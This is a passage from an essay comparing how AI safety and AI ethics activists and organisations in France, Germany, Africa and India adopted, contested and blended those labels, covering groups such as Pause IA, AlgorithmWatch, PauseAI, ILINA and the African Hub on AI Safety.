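The students gave their reasons in a press release, AGAIP (2025), and said they also wanted to debate with people on the site. Sadin's meeting took place near the summit, and artists' unions supported it, according to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). The Pause demonstration was much smaller. Antoine de Scorraille, a supporter who had taken the Cambridge course and attended an EA Global conference, appealed on the EA Forum for more people to come because "we are a handful".

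The other organisers seem neither to have joined forces with Pause IA nor to have attacked it, which is disengagement in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms. The Hiatus manifesto does not mention extinction or effective altruism. La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit* (2025), written four days after the demonstration, does not mention them either. It concentrates on public money for data centres, weaker planning rules and President Macron's promise to "accelerate".

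They agreed on much about the summit itself. CeSIA later quoted the same promise by Macron, also with disapproval. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* described French policy as more AI, bigger infrastructure and looser regulation. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the meeting a setback for managing AI risk. It criticised the programme for leaving out companies' earlier commitments to publish safety frameworks. La Quadrature du Net did not mention this omission.

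The French groups were probably divided more by their attitudes to technology than by the timing of the harms that concerned them. Da Rui and Fournes list being seen as Luddites among the main dangers to their movement. They refuse to associate it with general "anti-AI sentiment" and are wary of what they regard as an inflammatory and occasionally violent fringe. La Quadrature du Net, by contrast, launched Hiatus under the slogan of resisting "AI and its world". A Hiatus member who took extinction seriously might still have found Pause IA too friendly to technology.

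French critics have their own dispute about who belongs on the left, which did not arise from the row over *Stochastic Parrots*. The anti-industrial current began in the 1980s and 1990s around a journal and publisher, the *Encyclopédie des Nuisances*. A collective that draws on this current defends itself in Ricochets' *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle ?* against charges of being reactionary and indulgent towards the far right.

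### Some overlap by 2026

Pause IA found more partners when it talked about jobs. In the first half of 2026 it ran the French part of a PauseAI campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", with six partner organisations, demonstrations in three places and more than seventy testimonies. Da Rui and Fournes openly describe employment as an "accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophe. This adaptation is limited, since the local concern brings people in but the final demand stays the same. A trade unionist might reasonably ask whether Pause IA would still care about redundancies if a treaty stopped the AI race.

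In the autumn, L'Agenda Militant Indépendant listed separate events from the two kinds of activism. *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde* advertised an evening on 5 November with the environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre, on mining, click workers, AI in farming and "technofascism". Pause IA and a group called Stop The AI Race were organising a march for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, stressed the symbolism of the route. The march was to end at the Trocadéro, which the organisers described as the place where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* listed the march under ecology and under surveillance and civil liberties.

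Some sceptics were also having doubts. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, sets out the usual French argument that talk of apocalypse distracts from a financial bubble, deskilled work, concentrated wealth, military uses of AI and data centres' emissions. He then compares the dispute to the one over climate change a decade earlier, when critics accused "collapsologists" of dramatising the danger rather than asking who would suffer, and when. More careful accounts of unequal damage followed, but catastrophe remained a possibility. While joking with fellow sceptics about the odds of everyone dying by 2030, he began to wonder whether they could rule it out.

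French-language left-wing publications in Switzerland and Belgium have published both positions. *Vers l'IA-pocalypse?* (2026), in the Swiss anticapitalist paper solidaritéS, is an interview with a comrade who belongs to PauseAI, and the same issue has an article critical of the extinction debate. In Belgium, Gresea's *Penser et agir face à l'intelligence artificielle* includes both a social critique of AI and an argument for pausing superintelligence, headed "neither anti-tech nor techno-optimist". These publications are small, but they present the safety argument to their readers as part of a left-wing debate rather than as the position of an opposing camp.

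### Is effective altruism a foreign ideology?

French critics seem to have rarely attacked CeSIA as a foreign import, so the charge has drawn few replies. They could easily make it, because CeSIA's early funders included Longview Philanthropy, based in London; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money; and Effektiv Spenden, a German platform for effective-altruist giving.

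One reason is that few people there know the movement. Broi (2026), in *Effective Altruism*, an article for the French foresight journal *Futuribles*, says it is still little known but can direct money and influence research agendas. He treats the controversies around it as particularly American and calls the movement itself extremely varied. *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, an Agence France-Presse report from Paris published by Hürriyet Daily News, calls longtermism Silicon Valley's favourite philosophy. Its leading critic is Emile Torres, an American and a former longtermist. Pajot (2024), in a study for the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), argued that stories about AI risk partly steer the political debate over governance. The study covers risks to democracy and the environment, and risks in warfare and cybersecurity.

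French activists who complain of foreign influence usually mean people other than safety campaigners. La Quadrature du Net objects that Mistral, which the government presents as a guarantee of national sovereignty, has the American investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its shareholders. Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, whose programme safety campaigners dislike at least as much as Hiatus does.

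CeSIA's presentation of itself is the closest thing to a French reply. It calls AI safety a "socio-technical problem", says that society's response will be among the most important factors, and makes its case to the French public without asking them to accept a theory of future generations. Readers can therefore accept its proposals, such as independent audits, legal liability and compulsory incident reports, without having heard of effective altruism, though a critic could call this approach good marketing.

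### AlgorithmWatch against longtermism

AlgorithmWatch is a digital-rights group with offices in Berlin and Zurich. In the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explained why the group would not organise its work around artificial general intelligence. They accepted that AI carries long-term risks and that future people matter, but made three philosophical arguments against the reasoning of longtermists and effective altruists.

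The first is technological determinism. Someone supposes that AGI might arrive, then treats its arrival as given, and every other policy has to fit around it. Citizens can then ask how to align the coming system, but no longer which AI systems they want. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. They also quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that AI's total cognitive output will keep growing very fast unless several trends all stop.

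This is a good description of Altman but a poor one of campaigners. PauseAI exists because its members think people can stop the race, and da Rui and Fournes call the belief that nobody can a self-fulfilling prophecy. CeSIA writes that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". The paper cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's article "We Need to Shut it All Down" as an example of determinism, but calling for a shutdown assumes that one is possible. Safety groups do assume that companies will build very powerful AI if nobody intervenes. That forecast could be wrong, but it leaves open the political choice of whether to intervene.

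The second argument is that longtermists' calculations are falsely precise. Longtermists multiply the probability of a disaster by the value of everything it would destroy. If that includes practically endless future generations, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present. Loi and colleagues reply that the 1 per cent summarises personal opinions about something that has never happened, so it can't be confirmed by repeated trials, as the probability of a coin landing heads can. They add that such calculations are biased towards dangers with short, easily modelled causes. Human-rights violations could lead to disaster through a longer chain of events, by weakening democracy, which could prevent governments from cooperating and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They think that route is about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they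 admit that the suspected bias needs empirical research.

Part of this argument fails against a case for AI safety that ignores the far future. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting people not yet born. Fournes speaks of survival "past the next few years", and he and da Rui want people to see AI safety as a matter of self-interest rather than something they do for future generations. In its petition *L’IA doit être à notre service, pas à celui des milliardaires* (August 2026), WeMove Europe makes the case without any calculation. It points to AI systems that had recently hacked real companies, and asks for stronger data protection and a pause on dangerous systems until independent evaluators confirm they are safe.

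The complaint about the 1 per cent estimate itself is stronger, because leaving out future generations does not make the estimate more reliable. Safety groups still like such numbers. Da Rui and Fournes recommend donations to PauseAI as "high-EV" (high in expected value), and Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement within two years. It is hard to see what evidence could support that figure. Still, a government must decide how much to spend on an unprecedented danger even if it refuses to estimate it, and AlgorithmWatch says it is willing to borrow forecasting methods if they do not crowd out justice and autonomy.

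Loi and colleagues' third argument is that a programme to prevent extinction takes an ethical side, though it looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. They argue that its arithmetic relies on utilitarian ethics, in which benefits to some can outweigh wrongs to others. Dignity and rights count for less because they are hard to include in the calculation. On a rights-based view, by contrast, some acts are forbidden however large the benefit.

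But a rights-based view can also support AI safety. Da Rui and Fournes accuse some companies and governments of being ready to gamble everyone's lives without democratic consent. If people have a right not to have others impose a deadly risk on them, that accusation holds whatever the expected value. The charge of false neutrality fits PauseAI's politics better. For good tactical reasons, PauseAI chooses language and allies that appeal across the mainstream political spectrum. As a result, it says little about who should own AI, who should profit from it or who should bear the costs of a pause.

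Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermism suits AI companies because it directs attention to risks that do not threaten their profits. That argument was more persuasive when safety advocates mainly asked for research grants. Some now call for a halt to developing the most powerful models, which would hurt those companies far more than most of the measures rights groups propose.

### An imported opponent

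The paper says that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate, because one framework is designed to override the other. But six months earlier, rights groups and safety think tanks in Brussels had signed the same protest against the Code of Practice, agreeing that companies should assess discrimination without having to agree on moral philosophy.

Nearly all the opponents in the paper are American or British. Its evidence of political influence is a fellowship that placed an adviser with a US senator, and a footnote explains to European readers how a Senate office works and what the equivalent would be in the European Parliament. The paper discusses no German or Swiss safety groups, though PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its call for the government to support red lines.

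Loi and colleagues offer a much more local alternative. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, investigates data centres across Europe, and has tested how chatbots handled German regional elections and the Swiss national election. It found, for instance, that safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. The group would presumably be doing this work even if longtermism did not exist. Loi and colleagues therefore adopt the Anglophone rivalry but attach it to an existing European rights agenda.

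### A federation from Utrecht

PauseAI is a safety campaign that started outside the usual centres but uses much of their language. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI. Only a handful of people came. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, including those in Spain, Sweden, Czechia, Romania and Serbia.

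PauseAI reached this point on less than $600,000 over three years, roughly a fifth of what the Talos Network planned to spend in 2026 alone. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about longtermists' outsized resources applies to foundations and research institutes rather than to PauseAI. PauseAI is the part of the safety community that most resembles a social movement, and it has to ask the rest of that community for money. In mid-2026 it had enough to last only until October.

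PauseAI's chapters have some freedom to adapt. In Germany a volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people plan and advertise a first event, and then brings the group into a monthly call. If a local experiment works, other groups can copy it. But every chapter must adopt PauseAI's mission, public positions and messaging guidance. A chapter may add to these documents but not contradict them, and the central organisation can withdraw the chapter's licence to use the name. These rules make it difficult for a chapter to redefine AI safety around local problems the way Encode's overseas members did.

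PauseAI members' views vary more than the group's message. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. Groups focused on present harms co-organised the London chapter's largest march, which drew about 300 people in February 2026. PauseAI reports that people who came because of current harms ended the day supporting a pause. It does not report whether the extinction campaigners adopted any of these participants' demands.

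The safety groups also connect with one another without going through a single headquarters. Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety, which links people in the field across the continent, sat on CeSIA's first board. Groups in central Europe are newer and smaller. Czech volunteers who attended a PauseAI training conference in Brussels went home and organised what PauseAI calls the country's largest AI safety events of the year, and the MEP Ondřej Kolář hosted its conference at the European Parliament. The Romanian chapter was still on its first or second project. Young groups sometimes folded because one or two volunteers were too busy or a leader moved away. Da Rui and Fournes do not mention hostile ethics groups among the obstacles such chapters face.

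## What did African groups do with the labels?

Volunteers run several of Africa's AI safety groups, which grew out of effective altruism, mostly from 2022 onwards. African researchers who already worked on inequality and human rights built larger organisations with foreign aid money and called their subject "responsible AI" or "just AI". By 2025 people from both backgrounds were writing together under the label "safety".

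### Groups that grew out of effective altruism

Tim, then an information technology student in Kenya, took the introductory effective altruism (EA) course in early 2022 and learned through the EA Forum about an accelerator programme for university groups. After interviews and training, Tim opened a group at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, with weekly advice from a mentor. Free pizza and game nights helped keep people coming. Members argued constantly about factory farming, but Tim never mentions AI when describing the group. Tim advised other African organisers to offer EA to people rather than try to sell it.

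EA students at the University of Cape Town (UCT) had turned to AI by 2023, when they held what they called the first South African workshop on AI safety and governance, with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023) lists talks on technical research, African views on governance and the "African AI safety landscape". The workshop took place at IndabaX, an offshoot of the Deep Learning Indaba, which one of DAIR's African members had helped to found. Newcomers to AI safety and DAIR's members were therefore already moving in the same machine-learning circles.

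One of the speakers, Benjamin Sturgeon, became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship. Its operations organiser, Imaan Khadir, also directs Effective Altruism South Africa. More than 1,000 people from around the world applied for the fellowship, and each place cost about $20,500, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that ten people took part. The organisers wanted to give Africans a way into research and to attract foreigners who could not get visas for Britain or the United States.

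| Group | Founder or leader | Known outside money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Cecil Abungu | $294,000 from Open Philanthropy | Find talented Africans to work on large, neglected problems |
| AI Safety South Africa | Leo Hyams | $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute | Build research capacity and make Cape Town a safety hub |
| Equiano Institute | Jonas Kgomo | $2,450 through Manifund, after earlier grants of unknown size | Train African researchers in alignment and policy |
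| AI Safety East Africa | Immaculate Odwera and Mercy Kyalo | None | Teach the basics of AI safety and governance |

Nearly all of the known money went to two groups. AI Safety East Africa's founders paid for everything themselves in 2025. In their appeal on Manifund, they reported more than 150 applications, 40 learners in four cohorts and 22 who completed the course. The learners came from countries including Kenya, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Sudan. Odwera and Kyalo took only 40 because they did not have enough volunteers to teach more. They asked donors for up to $5,000, about a quarter of the cost of one Cape Town fellow, to finish the learners' projects and keep the group going.

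AI Safety Nigeria relied on its founder's time, volunteers and in-kind donations, and had recently started reading groups at two universities, according to Manifund's *Learn & Launch*. ASH Nigeria, a safety hub led by six people, directs people to BlueDot, ML4Good and MATS, as groups elsewhere do. It wants African researchers to help shape AI instead of receiving decisions made abroad, and hopes to become the first member of a pan-African network.

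Kgomo's Equiano Institute changed its label. In *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, a proposal on Manifund, Kgomo asked for $120,000 for a lab to study alignment in African languages, train scholars and investigate AI's economic effects. Anton Makiievskyi, a prospective donor, replied that only the training seemed likely to have much impact, and only if it found people who could contribute to "AI notkilleveryoneism", slang for work on preventing extinction. He thought scholarships might do that more efficiently than an African lab. Kgomo answered that grassroots labs such as Masakhane had worked well in Africa, and that alignment research should also reduce disparities and bias.

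Equiano raised about 2 per cent of its target. It later described itself as a "responsible AI research lab", trained United Nations diplomats and advised UN agencies, while its researchers still worked unpaid. The new label may have had more to do with its new clients than with a change of belief, since the lab kept a technical group on safety testing. But Makiievskyi's reply shows that adapting the imported agenda to African needs could make a lab look less valuable to the donors who had set that agenda.

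### Why should poorer countries care?

The ILINA Program, based in Kenya, went further in making a case for AI safety to poorer countries. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and lectures at Strathmore Law School. According to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*, his research covers catastrophic risk, traditional African thought on the long-term future and algorithmic discrimination, so it includes both AI safety and AI ethics.

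Open Philanthropy gave Abungu the $294,000 to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The description fits ILINA, although the foundation does not name the programme. In its 2024 call for applicants, ILINA offered fellows $3,500 each to work on AI, pandemics or animal welfare. A year later, its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* introduced AI governance in terms of AI's effects on the "long-term future".

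ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* listed "African AI policymaking" first among seven governance topics for the fifth round. Applicants could, for example, turn data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for governments there, but the aim was still policy "aligned with AI safety objectives". In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA told donors that it helps talented Africans into "AI x risk" (existential risk) work, and asked them to fund stipends of $12,000. Like Merry's translators, ILINA has two audiences, and it has adapted its methods more than its goal.

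Its researchers have argued for that goal in detail. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) examined the part poorer countries could play in governing catastrophic AI risk. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) explained what those countries have at stake. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers, most of which arise when a new AI capability combines with an existing weakness.

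The first danger is job loss. Many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour to attract factories and office work from abroad. If machines can do that work, companies in rich countries can bring it home and automate it, and the countries that build the models will collect most of the gains. The second danger is war, because AI could make armed conflicts more destructive in regions that already have many of them. The third is lasting dictatorship. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders or overthrow their rulers, but controllable AI systems would be less likely to do either. Corrupt courts and underfunded civil society would offer little protection.

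The argument about the fourth danger, manipulation, is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in poorer countries trust AI more than people in rich ones do, and add that less schooling may make people easier to manipulate. They base the second claim on misinformation research, which may not apply to a chatbot that adapts to each user. Trust in AI could also fall once people have bad experiences with it.

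Fifth, AI could deepen the dominance of Western culture. Developers train models largely on Western text and then adjust them using human ratings of their answers. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that linked this adjustment to a marked shift towards secular values between two of OpenAI's models. They doubt that further training on local data would help much, because it leaves the model's basic judgements in place.

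People in the ethics community could accept those five dangers with few changes. The sixth, that misaligned AI might cause mass death or extinction, comes directly from the safety literature and does not depend on any weakness specific to poorer countries. Abungu and colleagues still give two reasons why it should matter there in particular. It would be especially unjust for people to die because of a technology that richer countries built and mostly benefited from. Extinction would also violate the duty of care for future generations found in the traditions of many ethnic groups there.

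That second reason gives longtermism an African foundation, which is close to what Acharya meant by localisation. But Abungu and colleagues cite only one example to support it, a 1955 work on southern African communities by the anthropologist Isaac Schapera.

Abungu and colleagues also differ from most rights groups in their recommendations. They argue that national rules would be hard to enforce because people could reach foreign models through virtual private networks and the data centres might be abroad. They therefore recommend that governments appoint experts specifically on highly capable AI, include its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western states while the technology is still developing. They do not say what would make those companies listen.

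### Development money and the word "safety"

Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa in early 2024. Both trained in human-rights law and had been running research on responsible AI since 2021. The center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives its mission as reducing "global inequalities exacerbated by AI". Canadian and British public money helped pay for its Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 138 countries. The center also did funded work for the Gates Foundation and for Meta, and some critics of corporate power would object to the work for Meta.

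The Center also teaches courses. A 12-week course on AI ethics and policy, run with UCT's EthicsLab, had 20 participants in its first round. A week-long course on AI and human rights brought 50 people from 20 African countries to the University of Pretoria. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, also appointed the Center to assess how ready nine African countries were to carry out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

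UNESCO's work may help explain why African courses have "AI ethics" in their names, when few of the American and European critics' networks use the term for themselves. A pan-African fellowship in AI ethics and governance recently admitted more than 50 people (The Guardian Nigeria, *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance*). Osasuyi Dirisu of the Policy Innovation Centre told the fellows to see themselves as co-creators of knowledge.

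Research ICT Africa, also in Cape Town, uses the label "Just AI". In 2026 it appointed four researchers from southern African universities to three-month fellowships to help develop its "Just AI Framework of Inquiry" (Research ICT Africa, *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows*, 2026).

"Safety" became prominent in this part of the field on 28 September 2025, when UCT and the Global Center launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded it. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the Hub as the twelfth laboratory in an existing programme on AI for development, and the first to concentrate on policy and governance. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20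 in South Africa* promises tools for detecting risks in several African languages and a stronger African role in writing global rules. Neither government stated the Hub's budget.

At the launch, Jonathan Shock, who directs UCT's AI Initiative, explained the choice of subjects by saying that existential risks were important but that disinformation during elections, surveillance and lost jobs had received far less attention in Africa. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, also reports that Chinasa Okolo, founder of the research organisation Technecultura, said in the keynote that Western-centric approaches had dominated mainstream AI safety and often left out the lives of people in the global South. The Hub attached the foreign term "AI safety" to "peace and security", a standard phrase in African diplomacy that also appears in the name of an African Union department.

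The UCT AI Initiative's planned teaching mixes the AI safety and AI ethics agendas. The initiative lists an honours course in technical AI safety, workshops in which people try to make models misbehave, and quarterly hackathons, all familiar from safety groups. It also promises platforms where communities can report harm, and a curriculum in AI diplomacy for African policymakers.

The staff overlap as well. Shock is one of the Hub's lead researchers, and his AI Initiative is a partner in the fellowship run by AI Safety South Africa. Gathoni Ireri, who studies manipulation by AI, works for both ILINA and the UCT AI Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. Both sides also receive British public money. One agency pays for the Hub, and another gave AI Safety South Africa its grant for research on testing models. A strict boycott between camps would be hard to maintain in Cape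 Town, where the same few people work for several organisations.

### The African Agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) brought the two lineages together a month before the Hub opened. Seven of its 25 authors, including Samuel Segun and Adams, worked at the Global Center. Scott Timcke came from Research ICT Africa, and Shock from UCT. Abungu, Sumaya Nur Adan (his co-author in 2023) and Joanna Wiaterek of the Equiano Institute came from the safety side. Matthew Smith worked for IDRC, which announced the Hub soon afterwards. The paper is therefore partly a case for work that its authors and their funder were about to begin.

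Segun and colleagues define AI safety as a scientific field concerned with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks and harms" of frontier models. This list of risks is broad enough for almost everyone in this debate, but the definition covers only frontier models, the most advanced ones. Many of their examples involve ordinary systems, such as loan software that rejected Black South African women and facial-recognition cameras that people fear the authorities will use to watch activists in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. A few involve no AI at all, such as Nigeria's request that Twitter let it delete posts. In practice, they seem to treat any serious harm that AI causes or could make worse as a safety issue.

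They arrange the harms under the three headings of the International AI Safety Report:

- malicious use, including deepfakes, cybercrime, surveillance and abuse of women online
- malfunction, including unreliable medical tools and biased systems
- systemic risks, including lost outsourcing jobs, data centres' use of scarce water, and electronic waste

In this scheme, the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a malfunction, in which an AI system begins to act outside anyone's control. Segun and colleagues moved it to malicious use, in a passage on autonomous drones, mercenaries and terrorists who might seize military technology. There, it means that people lose control of weapons to other people. Their definition includes existential risk, but they say almost nothing more about it, and they leave out Abungu's sixth danger. The safety side supplied the name and the categories,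 but the ethics and development side had more authors and chose more of the content.

The paper's most quoted figure is that only 26.8 per cent of African states, or 11 of the 41 in the Global Center's index, showed any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Only Kenya had evidence of all three types of activity, which were government policies, government action and work by others. But the researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. The figure therefore mostly covers the period before "AI safety" became a common term in government, and it leaves out South Africa's draft policy of 2024.

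Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Governments should base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for affected communities.
2. An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and civil-society groups should teach people about AI and its dangers, in accessible language.
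4. An early-warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread, with standard tests covering at least 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security for at least ten years, publish yearly reports and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The human-rights proposal comes from the tradition of the digital-rights groups, and the institute follows the British and American model. The forum builds on the African Union's AI strategy, which had already called for a yearly conference. The warning system is the most original idea and probably the riskiest. It would search social media, messaging and radio for "incendiary narratives" and alert the authorities, journalists and peacebuilders. A government could use a system that finds incitement in Oromo to find dissent too, and Segun and colleagues themselves warn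 that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition.

At a webinar about the paper in September 2025, Darlington Akogo of the health-AI company minoHealth AI described asking an AI system called Moremi Bio, without safety restrictions, to design toxic substances. He concluded that the potential for misuse was serious. The test shows that an African developer can come to the issue of catastrophic risk through their own product. It does not show that an amateur could carry out an attack, because making a toxin is harder than designing one on a computer. Timcke agreed that the subject was urgent, but added that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*.

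### Does ethics lose its edge?

In June 2025, two months before the paper appeared, Segun had met an objection to this broad meaning of safety. At an EthicsLab webinar, he said that safety concerns whether a system works reliably and avoids unintended harm, while ethics concerns whether the system and the society around it are just. He then described AI safety in Africa as including exploited labour, human rights and environmental damage.

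Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when safety absorbs it. UCT EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) explains that people may then begin to treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. For example, engineers can make a data centre in a dry region safer by cutting its water use, but the people living nearby may want to decide whether to allow it there at all.

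The published proposals partly support de Vries's worry. Segun and colleagues write at length about lost jobs, water and electronic waste, but none of their five proposals deals specifically with any of them. They give a detailed plan for the more technical problems, deepfakes and untested languages. In June, Segun's fifth proposal was to enforce laws as well as pass them, which would have helped workers and communities more directly, but the annual forum replaced it in the paper. Still, their first proposal explicitly makes safety a matter of dignity, equity and justice, so they did not treat the problem as purely technical.

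De Vries's challenge was also a disagreement among colleagues, since the EthicsLab and the Global Center teach the ethics course together and Adams holds an honorary post at the lab. The webinar's participants argued about what the word "safety" might hide, but they did not accuse anyone of belonging to the wrong movement.

### "Is that really AI safety?"

The opposite complaint is that a broad definition makes safety indistinguishable from development work. An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, wrote on the EA Forum in 2026 that people who hear about AI safety work in Nigeria tend to pause politely, as if wondering whether it counts. The organiser insisted that it does, and that it differs from "AI for good", projects that use AI to improve harvests, diagnose disease or widen access to banking. In the organiser's view, safety concerns who controls advanced systems and whether institutions can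 cope when those systems arrive.

The organiser's own examples make the line between safety and ethics less clear. In one, developers align models with the values of mostly Western annotators, so the models can give wrong answers about mental distress to speakers of Yoruba, Hausa or Nigerian Pidgin. An ethics researcher would call that cultural bias. In another, AI could gradually weaken human oversight in countries with poor regulation, which is close to Abungu's argument about dictatorship. The organiser defends the boundary between safety and development much more firmly than the one between safety and ethics. That makes sense for a group seeking safety grants, because donors such as Makiievskyi want to know why their money should go to Africa and not to a laboratory in California.

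Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who also sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risks come from what a system can do, and Orembo accepts that those such as deception, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control are legitimate concerns. Deployment risks depend on the institutions that use a system and the people it affects. Orembo's examples include credit scores that exclude informal workers, digital identity schemes that people cannot refuse and automated welfare decisions with no right of appeal.

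Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm elsewhere. Safety rules often rely on working courts, strong regulators, reliable electricity and a free press. A company's published risk report may lead to action in a country that has these, but may not in one that lacks them. Orembo also cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that translation systems had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Tests seldom catch such errors because they rarely include the languages concerned.

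That last example does not fit neatly into the division between model and deployment risks. If a model translates a medicine's name wrongly, the fault lies in the model, and a laboratory could find it with a better test. But if a welfare office refuses appeals, no improvement to the model would give people a hearing. Testing models in more languages could therefore bring some of the missing harms into the global safety agenda, while addressing others would require lawyers, regulators and local organisations.

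Orembo criticizes the label but does not propose abandoning the safety agenda. Kenya had joined the international network of safety institutes without having an institute, and most African countries could not afford one. Orembo therefore wants a regional institute under the African Union that would test imported systems and involve civil society. The African Agenda, which had adopted the label, made a similar proposal a year earlier.

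### Shopping for ethics

Other writers object to both kinds of import. Nkwo and Adamu (2024), in *AI “Ethics Shopping” and “Governance Shrinking” in Africa*, accuse African governments and Western companies of "ethics shopping", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for choosing and mixing ethical principles to justify what one already wants to do. Nkwo and Adamu, who both work at British universities, see many African AI policies as mimicry, in which governments copy foreign frameworks to show that they are catching up while ordinary people have little say in the result.

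They also criticize the safety side, quoting the philosopher Daniela Tafani, who dismisses both algorithmic fairness and "value alignment" as distractions from legal regulation. On this view, the ethics researcher's bias audit and the safety researcher's alignment method both wrongly turn a dispute about power into a job for specialists. This is a more radical version of de Vries's question and resembles the French coalition Hiatus's refusal to accept AI even after experts have managed its risks.

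Nkwo and Adamu also warn that African countries depend on "handouts" from Britain, Canada, the European Union and big technology companies. Britain and Canada later paid for the African Hub. The charge of mimicry fits the Hub's name and red-teaming workshops better than its work on elections, surveillance and jobs, which were not the foreign institutes' main concerns. The charge also fits the EA-inspired groups, whose newcomers start with reading lists from abroad. But refusing foreign money is also risky. AI Safety East Africa had no outside funding in 2025, and its founders feared that it would become inactive.

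Nkwo and Adamu recommend making policy from the grassroots up and nationalising data, which they compare to crude oil. National control might give African countries something to bargain with, which the coalitions proposed by Abungu and colleagues would badly need. But it would also give the state large amounts of personal information. This could strengthen the governments conducting surveillance in countries where activists already fear facial-recognition cameras.

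## What did Indian groups do with the labels?

AI safety reached Indian universities through student groups, foreign courses and a little foreign money, much as it had in Kenya and South Africa. But India also had well-established digital-rights organisations, leading engineering schools and a government preparing to host a global AI summit in February 2026. Around the time of the summit, many people from these groups and institutions met under the heading "safe and trusted AI".

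### Talent for foreign laboratories

Readers of LessWrong have met in Bangalore since 2018, according to Bangalore LessWrong/ACX Group's *Bangalore LW ACX Group*. Effective altruists held their first Indian conference in Jaipur in January 2023, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our first conferences in Latin America and India* (2023). It drew 163 people, 70 per cent of them from India. The organisers of a conference in Delhi in December 2025 expected 300 people.

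*Inside EA India* reports a survey of the community conducted before the Delhi conference. In it, 58.3 per cent of respondents wanted sessions on AI safety and governance, more than chose any other topic. Only 60 people answered, mostly through the movement's own channels, so the figure describes keen members. Of the 55 who answered a question about obstacles, 30 cited a lack of relevant jobs and fellowships in India.

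The EA name did not always help. *Insights from a community builder in India* relays a volunteer's report that a college club refused an introductory talk because "EA is almost dead in India". Araújo heard that some Indian professors were also warning students off AI safety. *What 300 conversations taught us about community building in India*, by a team called INI, emphasises money more. INI's members worked full time on the community for a year, until January 2023. They write that people stop sharing contacts when funders are scarce, and that many young Indians expect to support their parents or siblings and cannot wait years for an unconventional career to pay. They also advise organisers not to become "an EA missionary", much as Tim had advised in Kenya.

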